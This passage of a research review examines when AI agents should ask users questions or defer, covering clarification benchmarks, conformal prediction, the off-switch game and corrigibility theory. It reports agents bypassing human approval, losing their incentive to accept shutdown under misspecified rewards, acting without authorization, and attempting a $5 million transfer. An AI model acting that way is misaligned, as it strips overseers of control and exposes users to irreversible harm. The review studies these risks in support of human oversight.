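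CONTRA can show that two answers lead to different programs, but not that the user cares about the difference. It also depends on running the alternatives safely, which an agent can't do when they involve making payments or sending emails.

### How well current agents ask

Agents need to ask enough questions as well as the right ones. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request, can ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then builds the software without further help. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, built software that passed every test in 67% of the tasks.

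GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, completed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. But the agents stopped asking too soon. Depending on the model, the client had fully explained, on average, only 34% to 54% of the missing requirements when the agent ended the conversation. The agents could work out some of the rest from the project files, but only reducing the number of questions would probably make their work worse.

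An agent that is busy writing code may not notice what is missing from a request, so Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, had a second agent look for gaps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair completed 69.4% of the underspecified tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent doing both jobs. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of this research, reports that the pair asked questions in 69% of tasks, with about 3.1 questions in each of those. With Kimi K2.6, the same setup also completed 69.4% of tasks, but it asked questions in 87% of all tasks, with about 8.7 in each of those. The Claude pair therefore averaged about 2.1 questions per task and the Kimi pair about 7.6 for the same success rate, although the two models also differ in coding ability.

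The two-agent method did worse when Fang and colleagues tested it with newer models on their own benchmark. It asked only 24% of the necessary questions, and Claude Code, running on a small open model, asked 6%.

### Using conformal prediction to decide when to ask

A rule that takes an agent's confidence at face value will fail if the agent is overconfident, as the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, address this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from the model's record on earlier examples. Their system, KnowNo, chooses a robot's next action as follows:

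1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

To set the threshold, the researchers label the correct action in *N* examples and record the model's confidence in it. Each example's error score is 1 minus that confidence. If the robot may fail in at most a share *ε* of cases, the system takes the *k*-th smallest error score, where

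*k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up*

and subtracts it from 1 to get the threshold.

For example, suppose that in nine examples the model's confidence in the correct action was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. For a success rate of 80%, *k* is 8. The eighth-smallest error score is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. Someone then tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else 0.10. Both bowls reach the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the scores were 0.85 for plastic and 0.10 for metal, only the plastic bowl would reach the threshold and the robot would go ahead without asking. For a success rate of 90%, *k* is 9 and the threshold falls to 0.10, so the robot would ask even with those scores.

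The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, but a worse model makes the robot ask more. In a kitchen task, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with one of Google's models and 86% with GPT-3.5. Overall, KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than simpler methods. When a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, the arm succeeded in 74% of trials with KnowNo and 38% when it never asked. But KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of those trials, which a real user might find intolerable.

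The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the examples and that the person answers correctly. It also treats all failures as equally bad. A robot that succeeds 85% of the time could still put the metal bowl in the microwave. A developer would therefore need a much stricter target for dangerous or irreversible actions, which would make the robot ask more often. *LBAP* (2024) tries to improve the confidence scores by also checking whether each action is feasible.

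A handful of options rarely includes everything a user might want a coding agent to build. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has the agent rate from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open, and ask the user a question if the rating is above a cutoff. This works for any request, but the rating is only the model's own estimate and comes with no guarantee.

### Asking everything at the start

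Questions disrupt users less right after a request, when users are usually still paying attention. Early questions also seem to help the agent more. Li and colleagues compared agents that asked all their questions before writing any code with agents that could ask at any time. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the tasks when it asked first and 26% when it could ask at any time. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39% and 13%, respectively. The researchers suspect that agents that ask midway confuse their old assumptions with the new answers. Both models were among the weakest in the study, so stronger ones may handle midway answers better.

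How quickly an answer loses its value depends on what information is missing. In one benchmark in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts in 78% of cases, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. The success rate was 50% for agents that learned it after 30% of the work, and by 70% the benefit had disappeared. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, remained useful until about halfway through the work. Very late answers sometimes left agents worse off than no answer.

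However, some questions arise only later. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients revealed an average of 69% of the requirements missing from their first message in the first quarter of the conversation, and the other 31% later. An agent might also discover in its third hour of work that two databases have nearly the same name. If it has to delete one, the user's earlier answers won't cover the choice, so it should ask again.

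### Offering options

Choosing from a list is usually quicker than writing an answer. *IntentRL* (2026) trains agents to find out what a user wants before doing research. It tells the agent to ask one concise question with two or three choices, because more would make the question seem complicated. KnowNo's method can also shorten the list, since the person sees only the actions that passed the threshold.

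If the right answer isn't on the list, a hurried user may pick the closest one. Even with good options, people may check the result less carefully afterwards, as Zheng and colleagues found. Before an irreversible action, one of the options should be to do nothing. "Should I delete the March backups or the April backups?" gives a user who wants to keep both no way to answer.

### Asking without stopping work

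A model normally has to wait for the result after calling a tool, including one that asks the user a question. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* explains how developers can let the model continue before the result arrives. The command-line version of Codex added questions that don't make the model wait in September 2026, according to *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026). Each new question appears collapsed, with a countdown timer that disappears once the user starts to answer.

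*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of two coding agents working for the same person. The first needs to know which time zone to use for daily sales totals. The second is programming a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped to wait for answers, although each may have other work it could do.

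In their mathematical model, an agent can also look for the answer in existing records, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

*q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)*

If *p* is 60% and *α* is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. Each failed search makes asking the user more attractive.

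An agent that has other work to do can have a reason to ask earlier, because it can keep working while the user answers. Wang and colleagues also prove that agents can't each set their own question's priority independently, because the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Their proposed policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents have good estimates of *p* and *α*.

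An agent that keeps working while it waits for an answer may have to redo any work that depends on it. For example, a different time zone could change every daily sales total the agent has already calculated. Irreversible actions have to wait for the reply. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system in which an agent waiting for confirmation can retrieve a user's history but can't take the action that needs consent. If the question expires without an answer, that doesn't count as approval. Any product that puts a timer on its questions needs a similar rule, because a user who doesn't reply may just be away.

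### Stating an assumption and continuing

Stating an assumption takes less of the user's time than asking a question, and the user has to respond only if the assumption is wrong. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec that suggested stating assumptions instead of asking trivial questions, but warned about mistakes that are hard to reverse, such as sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse.

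An agent can state an assumption only if it notices that it has made one. Fang and colleagues built a plugin that reviews Claude Code's work and lists the decisions the agent made without instructions. In 40 small tasks, the plugin found 262 decisions, 116 of which weren't in the agent's own report, but its independent review missed 89 that the agent had reported. With the plugin, Claude Code explained what the request left open, what it chose and what else it could have chosen for 46% of the decisions it reported, up from 3%.

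In a demonstration, a developer asked for support for a compression format called Brotli, and the plugin listed five decisions. One concerned a library that the feature depended on. Brotli needed a newer version of the library than the project required, so some users wouldn't get the feature even though the documentation described it. Without the list, the developer might have learned this from a complaint weeks later. The plugin raised the cost from $0.47 to $0.70, and its report appeared about 130 seconds after the request, while the coding took 40 seconds.

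This works only if someone reads the list in time. The plugin found more than six decisions per task, and a developer running several agents may soon stop reading them. Fang and colleagues have not yet tested how the plugin affects developers' effort. Stating an assumption before an irreversible action protects the user only if the agent also waits for a reply.

### Preparing a result before asking

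An agent can also do all the work it can undo, then ask before the final step. In its GPT-6.2 guide, OpenAI suggests letting the agent work in a separate copy of a project and prepare a draft of the change, which the user can then judge. For example, a list of the 214 files an agent plans to delete is much more informative than "Shall I clean up the old files?"

This form works best for irreversible actions, if the draft shows exactly what will happen and the agent then does exactly that. It works less well when the agent is unsure about the goal, as in the earlier website example. Checking a draft can also take longer than answering a question. A user can name a time zone in seconds but might need half an hour to notice the wrong one in a finished report. And users may approve the draft out of habit, as they do with permission requests.

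### Simulated users don't get tired

Most of these results come from simulated users, who answer every question without getting tired or annoyed. For CLARITI, GPT-5 played the person who had reported the bug and could consult the full report. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, instructs its simulated user never to contradict itself, but real users change their minds.

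Simulated users can also be more accurate than real ones, whose mistakes would go straight to the agent. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. About 300 of those contained an error at first, and about 60 still did after revision.

Benchmarks therefore probably overstate how much an agent would gain by asking real people questions. They may also understate the advantage of asking fewer questions. The simulated user answered GPT-5's fifth question as carefully as its first, but a real user might have given up by then, so CLARITI's advantage over GPT-5 could be larger with real people.

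*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) describes a coding assistant that detects vague requests and asks about them before answering. Participants strongly preferred it to ordinary language models. CollabLLM also did well with real users. But, as with the health chatbots, people can prefer an assistant in a study without choosing it again. Nobody has yet reported giving CLARITI or CONTRA to users who could switch to another product when they tired of the questions.

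## What agents designed to defer need from the people they ask

A coding agent that fails to ask a question usually wastes work, but some researchers have designed agents whose safety depends on asking. Their designs are mathematical models, not products, but each needs a person who will answer with reasonable care. Users' impatience could undermine these designs by training agents not to ask or by making people answer carelessly.

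### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, *U*, may be negative. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to maximize the value to the person.

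A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore keeps the gains and replaces the losses with 0. Compared with the better of acting and switching itself off, the robot gains

*Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)*

where *π(U)* is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. With a rational person, *Δ* is above zero whenever the robot thinks that both a gain and a loss are possible, even if the loss is very unlikely. A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting, and it does better by bypassing a person who might decide wrongly.

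The robot is making a permission request, as defined earlier. But the robot also learns something from the reply about what the person wants, so the same reasoning applies to a clarifying question, such as which of two customers should get a refund.

Greater uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait, but too much can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness especially when it had many actions to choose from.

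### Adding a question cost

In the original game, waiting does not reduce the payoff. Suppose instead that asking reduces it by *c*, and that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. The person answers correctly, so asking avoids the harm. Now suppose the agent's training signal records the harm as only −5.

| | Signal records harm as −50 | Signal records harm as −5 |
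|---|---:|---:|
| Apparent value of acting | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 |
| Value of asking | 9 − *c* | 9 − *c* |
| Agent asks if | *c* < 5 | *c* < 0.5 |

If asking a question lowers the payoff by 2, the agent with the accurate signal asks and averages 7. The other agent acts without asking because it estimates that acting is worth 8.5, more than the 7 from asking, but acting is actually worth 4. The mistake won't show up in its training records, because they contain the same error.

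A signal could understate the harm this much if it reflected only the user's share of the loss and that share was a tenth. Overconfidence about the chance of harm has the same effect. Users' impatience can also exaggerate the burden of asking, which the agent weighs against the harm. If annoyed users' ratings make a question with a true burden of 1 look like a burden of 6, the agent will act without asking even when its record of the harm is accurate.

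*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a similar weakness in agents that learn what people value. Programmers' errors in the agent's model of human values can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems that would obey such commands as long as one small, verified module worked correctly, even if the rest of the model was wrong. For an assistant, the equivalent might be a fixed rule to stop before deleting a database, however confident it is. Such a rule is much harder to write for clarifying questions, because nobody can list every ambiguity in advance.

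### People who answer carelessly

A person who doesn't read the question makes it worth less. In the same example, let *d* be the probability that the person stops a harmful action, and suppose they always allow a good one. Asking is then worth

*9 − 5(1 − d) − c*

so the agent should ask only if *c* is below 5*d*. If users refused dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers did (13.6% of the time), the limit would fall from 5 to 0.68. At the testers' rate after 50 or more requests (about 5%), it would fall to 0.25. Trivial questions therefore cost more than the seconds they take, because they can make later, more important ones less useful.

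Some people also block good actions. If they do so with probability *f*, the limit becomes 5*d* − 9*f*. For someone who answers at random, the limit is 2.5 − 4.5 = −2, so the agent shouldn't ask even if asking is no trouble. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

To represent human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the formula

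*π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))*

where a higher *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 10, the person would wrongly block the +10 action 27% of the time but allow the −50 action less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that people rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake. Anthropic's testers did nearly the opposite, approving most of the clearly dangerous commands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error, including this one, but a designer would first have to find out which pattern real users follow.

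Even a careful person may approve a harmful action if the agent knows something they don't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a broken shelf bracket. Grabbing an item from the shelf at high speed would be worth −840 on average, compared with +430 if the shelf were sound. The operator can't see the sensor data and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. For her, the action has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it. Asking would lower the robot's payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead and may topple the stack.

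If the operator knew that the robot asked only when it had found a danger, she would take the request as a warning and stop the action. A robot that asked every time couldn't warn her this way. Unlike Tong's robot, which can only ask or act, a language model can also mention the broken bracket, but that helps only if the operator reads the message.

### When obeying an imperfect person pays

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a robot that receives an order at each step from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that uses past orders to estimate what the person wants, and disobeys when a different action seems better.

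If the second robot has an accurate model of the person, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. It does better if the person makes mistakes, and its advantage is eventually largest with the least reliable people, although it takes longer to learn what they want.

But the advantage can disappear when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, these robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience until they have better models of people.

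They also propose a way to detect missing factors. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it would have done the same by following its own estimate, based on a single order. With a suitable estimation method, its choice should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, something is probably missing and the robot should keep obeying.

An assistant trained on a signal that ignores harm to colleagues resembles a robot whose model is missing a factor. It could be confident that the user wants a shortcut because nothing in its training counted against it. Milli and colleagues' robot receives an order at every step without having to ask, whereas an assistant that rarely asks has fewer chances to discover that its model is incomplete.

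### An agent that hands over to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can let a mentor choose its next action. The mentor can be a person or a program already known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models of the world until they cover more than a chosen share *β* of its belief.
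2. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models.
3. It picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by their probability, and estimates how well the mentor would do.
4. It hands over if that estimate exceeds the plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

For example, suppose an agent gives three world models probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Deleting old backups is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in those models, respectively, while keeping the backups is worth 0.5 in all three. If *β* is 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and prefers to delete. If *β* is 0.95, it must consider all three and prefers to keep the backups. If it couldn't keep the backups and every other plan also had a worst case of zero, it would let the mentor decide.

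Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's actual behavior are among the agent's models, that rewards never fall below a small positive minimum, and that the mentor is available at every step. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also probably never be the first to cause an event that hasn't happened before, as long as its models are rich enough to represent the event. The designers don't have to know what the event is. The probability that the agent respects this limit for its whole lifetime is at least

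*1 − (1 − β) / (k · w)*

where *w* is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world, and *k* depends on the event. If *k* · *w* were 0.01, a *β* of 0.9999 would guarantee at least 99%, while a *β* of 0.99 would guarantee nothing. The mentor can still cause the event, so designers have to trust the mentor not to. The full method also needs far too much computing power to be practical.

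The probability of needing the mentor falls toward zero over time, but Cohen and Hutter can't say how fast. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that, for a related agent that imitates its mentor, if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the expected total is finite. The agent could still ask forever. If it asked with probability 1/√*t* at step *t*, for example, it would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

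Sometimes an agent's need to ask for help doesn't decline. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because a single catastrophe can't be undone. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the behavior of the mentor it asks is simple enough to learn, the rate of asking can fall to zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone in situations similar to those it has asked about and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

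Such agents would tend to ask most when they are new, just when a customer is deciding whether to keep the product. A company could avoid some of these early questions by paying mentors to train the agent before release. Cohen and Hutter note that a period of mentor-led actions could greatly raise *w*, the probability the agent assigns to the true model. But paid mentors can't show an agent every situation its customers will face, and Cohen and Hutter's proofs don't cover a customer who stops answering.

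### Whether habits of asking generalize

The agents in these theories calculate whether to ask, while a language model's tendency to ask comes largely from training. An agent that calculates can rarely ask about small things and still defer on grave ones, because a wrong guess there does much more harm. But training a language model not to ask about file names might also make it less likely to ask about databases.

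Some evidence suggests that asking clarifying questions and leaving decisions to the user are separate habits. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on both, using important life decisions, such as quitting a job, for the second. Grok-4 was among the models that asked most, but its developer, xAI, had the lowest average score for leaving decisions to users (17.8%, compared with 59.5% for Anthropic). The second test may measure something else, though, because the simulated users had explicitly asked the model to decide for them.

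*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question more directly with 263 pairs of agent tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task and refuse or ask in the other, and it scores only if it gets both right. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 51.6% when an instruction lacked a detail and 43.3% when it was ambiguous, but only 6.7% when the action was high-stakes. It was also one of three models that tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

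DeepSeek V4 Pro was an extreme case. Across the 17 models, the average score on missing and ambiguous instructions correlates at about 0.4 with the score on high-stakes actions. That suggests some connection, but with so few models the correlation could be due to chance. General ability could also raise both scores.

Models may also fail to adjust to what is at stake. When they should have refused or asked, they did so about equally often whether the task would change something (63.0%) or only required a report (62.0%). *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that, in one condition, four of 13 agents did adjust, acting 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action could be undone. But some agents asked when nothing was unclear and still acted at their usual rate when a tool had cut off information they needed.

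Training in one area also appears to affect asking in another. CollabLLM, trained on coding tasks, asked more often in conversations about written passages, even when the user's question was clear. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) found a more worrying effect in models trained on one kind of task and tested in another area. They wrote what looked like requests to the user but acted in the same turn, sometimes without the information or authorization they needed. Training on tasks similar to the test tasks reduced the problem. The paper measured patterns in the models' output, not real requests to users.

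How a model is trained may determine how broadly it applies a habit. Anthropic found that training on cases resembling a misbehavior test improved results on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of AIs behaving well generalized much better. If asking works the same way, penalizing questions about file names might affect little else, while teaching a model that users hate interruptions could affect everything it does. Researchers could test this directly by training otherwise identical models in these two ways and comparing how often they ask before irreversible actions.

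Even a model that learned perfectly from users when to ask might not ask about the most serious matters. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, found that demand for confirmation seemed to depend on whether an action was irreversible or visible to other people. Demand was similar for the low-stakes tasks and the task that the researchers had presented as having the highest stakes. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that users may not object when an agent doesn't ask about something serious that only they can see.
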